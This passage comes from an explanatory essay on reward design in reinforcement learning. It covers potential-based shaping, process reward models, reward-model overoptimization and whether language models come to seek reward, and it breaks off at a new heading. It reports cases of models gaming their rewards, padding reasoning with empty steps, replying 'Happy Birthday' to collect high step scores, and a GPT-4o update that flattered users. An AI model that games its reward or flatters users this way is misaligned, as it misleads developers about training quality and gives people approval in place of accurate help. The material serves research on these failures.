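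Critics have recently come back into partial use, mainly because long tasks take a lot of compute to run. Wei and colleagues compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. PPO generally did better when each update used few attempts, and GRPO caught up as the number grew. With agents that worked by typing commands into a computer, PPO led by up to 5.9 percentage points at the two smaller batch sizes, and the methods tied at the largest. The exact margins are uncertain because Wei and colleagues trained only one agent per setting on these tasks. Hou and colleagues report that their method, which uses a critic, beat GRPO on coding and mathematics and was used in training the open model GLM-5.2.

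These critics have less influence over the actor than the one in CoinRun did. Hou and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ to the length of the task, and Wei and colleagues also tested this setting. In long tasks, it gives the actual outcome at least about 51% of the weight at every step, compared with 0.6% for a CoinRun action 100 steps from the end. Wei and colleagues also give the critic information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem. Both measures should limit the damage from misattached value. But the studies measured how well the trained models performed and did not test what the critics had attached value to.

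The critic has no role in choosing a model's answers after training, so any learned value that affects a deployed model must be in the model itself. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for it there. They trained a small network to predict whether a language model's answer would be correct, using the model's internal activity before it began the answer. The predictions were moderately accurate, and stayed about as accurate when the network could read fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer.

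Xu and colleagues then switched off the 1% of neurons in a layer that mattered most for this prediction. Across four layers of one model, average accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Switching off the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 74.6%. In a test on one of these layers, performance on factual questions barely changed. Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, partly because some of the neurons may be unusually active ones that the model needs for many purposes.

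Even if the finding holds up, predicting success isn't the same as wanting it. A neuron that distinguishes easy questions from hard ones would also predict correct answers. To learn what the neurons track, researchers could use problems in which a feature that usually accompanies correct answers, such as a familiar format, no longer does. They could also change which answers earn a reward and measure how much new training the neurons need before their predictions match the new rewards.

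## Paying agents for intermediate steps

Designers often reward agents for intermediate steps, although the agents in Keys and Chests got no reward for picking up keys. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never get there by accident, and then it has nothing to learn from. Engineers call adding these extra rewards reward shaping. They borrowed the word "shaping" from Skinner, who used it for training an animal by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behavior he wanted.

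In the earlier chip example, the trainer's bonus of 0.5 was reward shaping, and it gave the chip value in its own right.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). It collected reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and moved away without penalty on the rest.

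The agent eventually reached a goal 1,000 meters away. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024) describes the solution as two separate neural networks, one for balancing and one for steering. Some twenty years after the original experiment, Le, Chung and colleagues used newer algorithms to train a single agent to do both, without the shaping rewards that had made up for the earlier, weaker learning method.

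### When a token pays too well

Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can pick up a token and exchange it on the next step for a reward of 1, ending the episode. It can also drop the token and pick it up again. To speed up learning, the designer adds a reward of 0.25 for each pickup.

An agent that picks up the token and exchanges it gets a return of $0.25 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.15$. An agent that picks up and drops the token forever earns 0.25 on every second step, and each payment is worth 0.81 times the one before. Its return is

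$$\frac{0.25}{1 - 0.81} \approx 1.32$$

so the best policy is never to exchange the token.

The agent correctly judges that looping earns reward, because the designer rewards each pickup. A token with only temporal-difference value would give it no reason to loop.

In this example, any bonus above about 0.21 makes the loop better than the exchange. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit falls to about 0.02, because a more patient agent gives more weight to later pickups. A bonus that is harmless for one agent can therefore make the loop the better choice for another that differs only in having a higher discount factor.

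Rewarding only the first pickup would stop the loop, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which course of action is best. Suppose the agent could also walk straight to the food and get the reward of 1 on its first step. Without a bonus, this route returns 1, compared with 0.9 for the token route. With a single bonus of 0.25, the token route returns 1.15, so the agent takes the detour.

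### A bonus that leaves the best policy alone

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one kind of bonus avoids both problems. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the agent's discount factor. The agent earns a bonus when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays it back when it returns.

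Let the potential be 0.25 while the agent holds a token and 0 otherwise. Picking up the token earns a reward of $0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.225$. Dropping it one step later gives a reward of $-0.25$, or $-0.225$ after discounting, so the loop returns 0. If the agent instead exchanges the token, it gets 1 but loses 0.25, for a return of $0.225 + 0.9 \times 0.75 = 0.9$.

| | No bonus | 0.25 per pickup | Potential of 0.25 |
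|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, then exchange | 0.9 | 1.15 | 0.9 |
| Pick up and drop forever | 0 | 1.32 | 0 |

The same cancellation happens on every path. Over an episode of $n$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The agent can't change where it started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and their order stays the same. As Klassen notes, this also protects policies that are nearly the best.

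The theorem holds even if the potential measures progress poorly, but it has conditions. In episodes that end, the final states must have a potential of 0, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). Suppose a designer gives a held token a potential of 2, and the agent can end the episode by leaving with the token. If the designer forgets to set the potential to 0 at the end, the agent gets a return of $0.81 \times 2 = 1.62$ for leaving, which is more than it gets for exchanging the token.

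The discount factor in the bonus also has to match the agent's own. If the designer leaves it out and uses the plain difference in potential, a token with a potential of 3 brings a bonus of 3 when picked up and a penalty of 3 when dropped. The agent discounts the penalty because it comes later, so it gains 0.3 each time it picks up and drops the token. Repeating this forever returns 1.58, more than the 1.2 from exchanging the token.

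Rewards written by language models often don't meet the conditions of the potential-based shaping theorem. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) names two well-known systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, whose step-by-step rewards are not differences in potential, so a bad output from the language model can change which policy is best. The paper recommends using the language model to generate a potential instead.

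### What the theorem does not protect

The theorem compares finished policies, but an agent in training may be far from the best policy. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent given a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as an agent that gets no bonus but starts with its value estimates set to the potential. In the example, giving the agent the bonus is the same as starting it with an estimate that a held token is worth 0.25. The bonus is then an initial cached value, which experience can correct.

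A good potential helps the agent learn faster. If the designer knew the true value of every state and used it as the potential, every correct move would earn exactly 0 and every mistake would bring an immediate penalty. In the token example, the penalty for dropping the token would be 0.19. Ng and colleagues tried rough estimates of these values, including one for a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. Each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated number of steps in the whole task.

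A bad potential slows learning. If it makes an agent overestimate a useless object's value by 8, the agent needs seven corrections at a learning rate of 0.5 to bring the error below 0.1. If training ends before then, the agent will behave badly, even though the best policy never changed. The theorem also doesn't remove faults in the original reward or address value attached to the wrong thing. That can happen without any shaping, as it did when agents in CoinRun ran to the wall.

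### Rewarding the means on purpose

Some agents can't reach the best policy however long they train, because they live too briefly, see too little or can't plan far enough ahead. For them it can help to change what counts as reward. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, looked for the reward function that makes a given agent do best by a separate measure, which they call fitness. If $h$ is the history of the agent's life when it learns from reward function $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness it achieves, the optimal reward function is

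$$r^* = \arg\max_r\; \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

averaged over the environments the agent might live in. Nothing requires $r^*$ to resemble $F$.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions on agents that lived for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. An agent gained fitness only when it was not hungry, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, so water was useful only as a means to food. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalized thirst. The best penalty was small, about 0.04 per step. Other reward functions made avoiding thirst so rewarding that the agents stayed free of thirst for much longer but didn't eat often enough, much like the agent that never exchanged its token.

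In another experiment, agents got food from boxes, but in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions penalized hungry agents less when they opened a box (−0.01) than when they didn't (−0.05). Agents with this reward practiced opening empty boxes and were ready when food appeared. An ordinary learned value for opening boxes couldn't have encouraged this practice, since no food had yet come from a box. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that a potential-based bonus would probably have worn off too early.

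They also report a larger effect in an agent that couldn't see its food. The agent searched three dead-end corridors for a worm, and each time it ate one, another appeared in a different corridor. When rewarded only for eating, it got stuck and ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps, while an agent moving at random ate 60.5. When the first agent was also rewarded for actions it had not taken recently, it ate 408.7, because it kept checking the corridors in turn.

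The benefit depends on the agent's limits. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, 2010) let a similar agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. The extra reward for neglected actions helped at intermediate depths, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. It no longer helped once the agent could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere. When the worm was hidden, the agent with the extra reward ate about 65% as many worms as an agent that kept track of where it had already looked.

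These results give some support to Rigoli's suggestion that valuing a cue for its own sake may have evolved because it simplifies decisions, but they don't show that animals turn learned values into rewards. Singh and colleagues treat intermediate rewards like these as primary rewards, fixed before the agent's life begins, and distinguish them from the values the agent learns. The method needs a measure of fitness and thousands of trial lives in environments like the one where the agent will be used. A designer who guesses the reward has neither, and Randløv and Alstrøm's first guess led their agent to ride in circles.

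### Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

When a language model solves a problem in writing, a single reward at the end doesn't show which of its many steps were right. A process reward model scores each step, whereas the reward models used for chatbots score whole answers. Its training labels come from people who mark each step or from rollouts, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step and the label is based on how often it succeeds. Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) note in *ScalePRM* that the most widely used dataset took 800,000 human labels to cover only 12,000 problems.

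Developers first used the scores to choose the best of many finished answers, which works well. When they use the scores as reward, however, the model can learn to write whatever scores highly. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers plus the sum of its step scores. This model did worse than one rewarded only for correct answers. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.98 and 0.97. It then added steps that were just a single word or an emoji. Each of these still scored between 0.12 and 0.20, and the whole answer earned 146.42.

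Other ways of combining the scores create other incentives. Suppose a solution has three steps that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the last because it contains a mistake. The model could pad the solution with five empty steps that score 0.9 each, or stop after the first step. Leaving aside any reward for the final answer, the totals are:

| | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.3 |
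| Three steps and padding | 6.5 | 0.81 | 0.3 |
| First step only | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Adding up the step scores rewards an agent for padding its work with extra steps. If scores can be negative, a sum can also favor stopping early, because each further step may lower the total. Averaging the scores rewards padding too, but it rewards stopping early even more. Using the lowest score removes the benefit of padding but still rewards stopping early. Researchers have seen both padding and early stopping. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists reports of too few steps, overly short steps and meaningless repetition.

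The reward also depends on what counts as a step. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) lets the model number its own steps, and acknowledges that the model could earn more by splitting one large step into many small ones.

### Paying only for progress

Potential-based shaping rewards the change in a score instead of the score itself. A model that splits a step in two then earns the same total, and an empty step that leaves the score unchanged earns nothing. Gao and colleagues tested a version called Delta, in which the reward is the difference between the scores of adjacent steps. They also tested Clip, which subtracts a threshold from each score and sets anything above 0 to 0, so no step can earn a positive reward. Both stabilized training in models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Clip removes the incentive to add extra steps, but it may discourage the model from attempting hard ones,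 because a hard step can still lose reward while an empty step that scores well loses nothing.

*TACO* (2026) applies the idea to a model that can use tools. The potential is whether the model would answer correctly if it had to answer now. A tool call that turns a wrong answer into a right one gets a reward of 1, and a call that makes no difference gets 0. This kind of reward would have discouraged agents from collecting surplus keys.

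Rewarding gains without penalizing losses lets an agent collect extra reward by repeatedly losing and regaining ground, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. Suppose a model's confidence in the correct answer, measured from its starting level, goes 1, 3, 2, 3, 4 over five steps. Rewarding every rise gives $1 + 2 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 5$, although confidence rose by only 4 overall, and another dip and recovery would add more. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents this by rewarding only increases above the previous peak, which gives $1 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 4$. Unlike a reward based on a true potential, this one subtracts nothing if the model reaches a peak and then abandons the correct answer.

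*SHAPE* (2026) uses a potential with a discount that depends on length. A discount slightly penalizes steps that leave the potential unchanged. With a factor of 0.95, a step that leaves the potential at 0.8 scores $0.95 \times 0.8 - 0.8 = -0.04$.

These designs use the theorem's formula more often than they qualify for its guarantee. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the differences over a chain of reasoning add up to the score of the finished chain. The theorem requires the final potential to be 0, but this score isn't, so the sum can affect which answer is best. *TACO* compares whole attempts with one another instead of paying exactly by the step, and describes the theorem as an argument for the design's soundness, not a guarantee for the whole system.

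### Paying for the weakest step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) bases the returns for a chain of reasoning on its lowest step score. A chain is only as good as its worst step, and developers already used the lowest score to choose among finished answers. In the paper's method, every step up to and including the worst one receives the worst score as its return, and later steps receive 0.

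The experiments used three models from the Qwen2.5 family, trained on about 8,000 mathematics problems. With summed scores, training of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model collapsed at training step 25. By training step 80, its average on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, from 39.5% before training. The model had learned to write the high-scoring steps that plan a solution and to leave out the solution. When the minimum score was used instead of the sum, the same model reached 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% it reached when trained only on whether its final answers were correct. It matched that version's accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

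But using the minimum only delayed the problem. Around training step 270, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The process reward model processes text from left to right and scores each step without access to later steps, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. This happened in every run that used only step scores. The 49.3% figure comes from the best saved version of the model, so it doesn't reflect the later decline.

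Cheng and colleagues found that checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average to 53.3%. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The average on the other four benchmarks rose from 45.4% to 46.0%. But the other two models improved by 2 and 3 points, so the checked answers probably did help.

Checking answers doesn't remove the risk entirely. In another run, with the weight of the step scores doubled, training collapsed at step 365. A few long, highly repetitive answers had passed the check because their final results were correct, and within five updates the model had learned to repeat itself.

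One way of calculating the baseline, the average that each answer's score is compared with, caused a further problem. It penalized answers with more steps even when the total scores were equal. The model learned to put its entire solution into one enormous step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps.

### Judging the steps without paying for each one

Rahman and colleagues used a process reward model that writes out a check of each step and then gives one verdict on the whole solution. The reward is this verdict alone, rather than a sum of scores. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, up from 34.5% before reinforcement learning. It averaged 43.9% when the reward was whether the final answer matched the known one, and 44.1% when the reward model judged the steps without writing out its reasons. Most of the advantage over rewarding correct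 final answers therefore seems to come from the written checks.

They also required a valid format, with a single answer and nothing after it. This blocks some kinds of padding regardless of how the reward model scores the extra text.

A crude reward for steps doesn't always lead to padding. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on a model that earned 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whether or not they were right. On 1,319 test problems, it wrote an average of 6.13 lines. Correct solutions had more lines than incorrect ones (6.47 against 5.51) and a larger share of lines with arithmetic, which suggests the extra lines weren't empty padding. But the bonus stopped at three lines, so a fourth line earned no extra points. The result fits the worked examples, in which the trouble comes from rewards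 that an agent can collect repeatedly.

All these methods depend on accurate scores. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites evidence that, on problems unlike those in training, trained process reward models do worse than ordinary language models asked to judge the steps. Developers now also train process reward models to score the actions of web-browsing agents, where a wrong score can reward a useless click.

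## Whether reward models drift from the judgments they stand for

The reward model that gave high scores to "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday" had helped the same policy solve mathematics problems earlier in training. The reward model had not changed, but the policy had begun to write replies that the model scored inaccurately. People may use "drift" for this problem, for changes to a reward model caused by retraining, or for changes in human judges' opinions. These problems have different causes and need different fixes.

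### From choices to scores

Suppose a reward model scores answer A at 1.0 and answer B at 0.4. Developers usually convert such scores into a predicted human choice with the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by comparing them in pairs:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The gap of 0.6 gives A a 65% chance of being the preferred answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the chance given to the answer the person picks, which comes to 0.44 for A and 1.04 for B. Each choice also moves the gap in proportion to the chance given to the other answer, so picking A widens the gap with a gradient of 0.35 and picking B narrows it with a gradient of 0.65.

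If 80 of 100 people pick A, training settles on a predicted chance of 80%, which takes a gap of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ between the two scores. The gap therefore reflects how many people preferred A, not how strongly. If all 100 pick A, the gap keeps growing until training stops, because no finite gap gives a predicted chance of 100%. So an answer that everyone finds slightly better can end up further ahead than one that most people find far better.

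The policy then writes new answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, give the usual reward for this stage:

$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the same probability before this training. The second term penalizes the policy for making an answer much more likely than it used to be. If the original policy wrote A and B equally often, the best policy under this reward favors A by odds of $e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$. With the gap of 1.39 and $\beta = 1$, it writes A 80% of the time, which matches the share of people who chose A. With $\beta = 0.5$ it writes A 94% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it almost never writes B.

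Weakening the penalty also amplifies mistakes. If the reward model scores a wrong answer 0.1 higher than the right one, the error hardly matters at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.01$, the best policy favors the wrong answer by about 22,000 to 1.

### Three meanings of drift

Suppose the judges compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer ones because they were more complete. The reward model learns to add half a point per 100 words. The policy then starts writing 1,000-word answers, which score much higher although readers find them tedious. The reward model's learned values have not changed. The model was rewarding length from the start, because length went with completeness in the answers the judges compared, and the mistake becomes visible when the policy writes much longer answers.

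If developers collect judgments of the 1,000-word answers and retrain the reward model, its learned values change. The retrained model may match people's judgments more closely or, if the new data are poor, less closely. Comparing scores across versions requires care, because retraining could add 3 to every score without changing the difference between any two.

People's judgments can also change. Suppose 80% of judges preferred A to B when the developers collected the data, but only 40% would now. The correct gap between the rewards for A and B has gone from 1.39 to −0.41, but the model still gives 1.39. More policy training can't correct this stale value.

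Developers can tell these cases apart with fairly simple checks. Having people judge the policy's newest answers shows whether a fixed reward model fails on them. Having people judge the original pairs again shows whether judgments have changed. Scoring one set of answers with the old and new reward models shows what retraining changed. Researchers have studied the first problem far more than the other two.

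### The 2022 overoptimization curves

To find out when a fixed reward model goes wrong, researchers need a true score to compare it with, but human judgments of thousands of new answers are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized policies using only the proxy's score and tracked how the gold score changed.

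They measured how far each policy had moved with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the answers that the new policy writes. Writing $d$ for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score followed one formula when the system picked the best-scoring of $n$ answers and another when it used reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

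The researchers fitted these constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty above. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the gain from moving away from the original policy, and $\beta$ is how quickly that gain shrinks. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, picking the best of $n$ raises the gold score to a peak of 1 at $d = 2$. The gold score falls back to its starting value at $d = 4$, and beyond that the answers are worse than the original policy's. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The proxy score keeps rising in both cases, so developers who watch only that score would think the answers were still improving.

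Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it held up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Larger proxies degraded more slowly. More comparisons helped once there were about 2,000, but with fewer the proxies did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, although we might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. This comparison covers only two policy sizes, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

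Random error can't by itself explain the fall in the gold score. If true quality and the proxy's error both follow bell curves with equal spread, half of any rise in the proxy score is real on average, so the gold score rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mainly from answers outside the range of the training data, where a feature such as length no longer correlates with quality. In related experiments, they had seen trained policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

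Because the gold model was right by definition, the experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. Real reward models can therefore fail in ways these curves don't cover.

### What later experiments changed

Some newer methods train the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities imply a score for each answer. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for the gold score. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds it in both kinds of training and in systems that only select among finished answers.

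The 2022 work also predicted the effect of retraining the reward model during the run. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the formula gives an extra gain of $\beta d \log k$. Every added round increases the gain, but by less than the one before. Going from one round to two adds $0.69\,\beta d$, a third round adds $0.41\,\beta d$ and a fourth adds $0.29\,\beta d$.

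Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, again with a large reward model in place of people. In each round, the latest policy wrote answers to 1,000 instructions, the large model judged them, and the researchers trained a new proxy. The proxy and gold scores came closer together over the rounds. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive beyond that point. But the gains leveled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four with every design the researchers tried.

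The shrinking gains roughly match the 2022 prediction, but the experiment didn't test it exactly, because the most reliable version restarted from the original policy in every round, while the formula assumes that each round continues from the last. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the last policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, even though the later reward models were new. Correcting a reward model therefore doesn't necessarily correct a policy already trained on that model's errors. The same was true of the actor and critic in CoinRun, for a similar reason.

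The 2022 curves didn't say clearly how the number of human comparisons affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in true quality:

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence the developers allow, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, and $p$ is the share of them relevant to a given prompt. The first limit applies because a policy that stays close to the original can't concentrate on rare, excellent answers. The second applies because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. In this model the comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$. The best of $n$ draws from a bell curve is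 only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the average.

If 1% of answers are relevant, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.3 standard deviations, and a million allow up to 4.5. A hundred times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by a little over a third, and it raises the largest useful KL divergence from 5.3 to 9.9. Beyond that limit, moving the policy further from its starting point brings no more gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

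Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$ for the smallest proxy) much better than $M$ ($0.571$). $\log M$ fitted that proxy nearly as well ($0.990$), but the square root fitted the larger proxies better. The pattern held even when random noise flipped a third of the labels. However, the researchers only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written. They didn't train a policy or use human judges, so the law still needs testing under those conditions.

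### Length and agreement

Length is the best-documented bias in reward models, partly because it is easy to measure. Rafailov and colleagues found that, when judging beyond their training data, smaller models and models that had moved less from the starting policy relied more on length. Adding a correction for length changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the starting policy, but it didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. This suggests that length is one of several features a policy can exploit, so the policy can switch to another if developers stop rewarding length.

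Fuller answers are often better, so a reward model isn't always wrong to score long answers higher. It is biased if it scores the longer of two answers higher when people consider them equally good. Similarly, users are often right, and a good answer then agrees with them, so a test for bias toward agreement has to use cases where the user is wrong.

The best-known case of excessive agreement is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Among several changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened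 its main reward signal, which had been limiting this behavior.

A combined reward can come to favor flattery without any single signal going wrong. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.2 and 1.0. If user ratings make up 0.2 of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher, 0.84 to 0.68. At a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.68, so the policy learns to flatter even though neither signal's scores have changed.

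OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But the company judged that trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of evidence it had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to get good ratings was bound to do well. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released the update anyway.

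This account is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake. The company did not publish an experiment that removed only the user ratings, or a figure for how strongly those ratings favored agreement. The ratings probably contributed, but how much is unknown.

The case also shows that "human judgment" can mean several things. A user who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up is reporting a real reaction, but may regret the advice a month later. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A reward model can match the ratings perfectly and still fail to predict what the same people would say later. Showing that people's standards changed between labeling and release would require repeated judgments of the same answers, which this case doesn't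 provide.

### A currency that nobody can spend

A reward model works somewhat like a currency. The policy earns points that stand for human approval, and people's comparisons of answers set the exchange rate. That rate holds for answers like those people compared but can fail for others.

Wolfe's chimpanzees soon ignored brass slugs because they tried to spend them and got no grape. A policy has no such test because it never exchanges its points for anything. If a 1,000-word answer earns five points that no reader would endorse, the policy gets the same update as it would for five deserved points. Nothing like extinction occurs until developers bring in new judgments.

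But approval isn't a backup reinforcer for the policy as the grape is for the chimpanzee. The chimpanzee already wanted grapes before it learned to value tokens. The policy had no prior desire for approval, so the score can't have acquired its value that way. The score is itself the reward in training, and only the developers care about the approval it is meant to represent. Making approval worthless would not be a devaluation test of the policy, because approval affected its training only through the score.

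An animal can also see and save its tokens, whereas a chatbot in training usually isn't shown its score, which only determines how the training process adjusts the network. An overlong answer therefore isn't a form of hoarding, nor is it evidence that the model wants points. The reward model is closer to an appraiser than to a token, since it scores each answer separately.

Human judges can make the same mistake as the trainer who gave a bonus for each chip. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will lead to it. For example, a judge may prefer answers with references because references usually go with accuracy. If the reward model learns to reward references for their own sake, though the judge valued them only as a means, the policy can earn that reward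 with references that support nothing.

### Whether models come to pursue the score

A policy can exploit a reward model without having any concept of reward. For example, training may strengthen a habit of writing long responses, which then continues whether or not anyone is scoring them. Whether a model tries to get a high score is a separate question, and much of the disagreement about it comes from people using "reward" to mean different things.

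Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that we should not expect most agents trained by reinforcement learning to be reward optimizers. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. Most agents won't be like this, Turner argues, because reward strengthens whatever led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The reward strengthens the robot's tendency to reach for trash it sees. It doesn't strengthen thoughts about the button unless the robot was already acting on them.

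Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward doesn't necessarily make reward their goal, because training selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward at a trash can that is the only red object in the room, training favors going to red things as much as it favors earning reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people don't generally make that their goal. The theorems that guarantee a reward-maximizing policy don't show that real agents will seek reward either, because they assume that the agent explores widely enough to discover every source of reward. A real agent that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

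Others disagree. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's argument covers only methods such as PPO that adjust a policy without a model of the environment. An agent that plans ahead with a learned model of its reward represents reward explicitly and can aim at it.

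Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that working out what the grader wants is useful to a language model in almost any training environment. Suppose a model trains on 100 kinds of task in equal numbers. A trick that works on only one kind can be strengthened in at most 1% of attempts, while a habit of asking what the grader will check can be strengthened in all of them. Turner's essay acknowledges that a broad range of tasks might have this effect, and that it had not analyzed models that begin with language training. Such a model has read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning starts, so it can already have the thoughts that the robot lacked. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022.

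I think the 2022 argument refutes the claim that reward must become the goal by definition. It is much weaker as a forecast for language models, where the evidence has to come from measurement.

### What the measurements show

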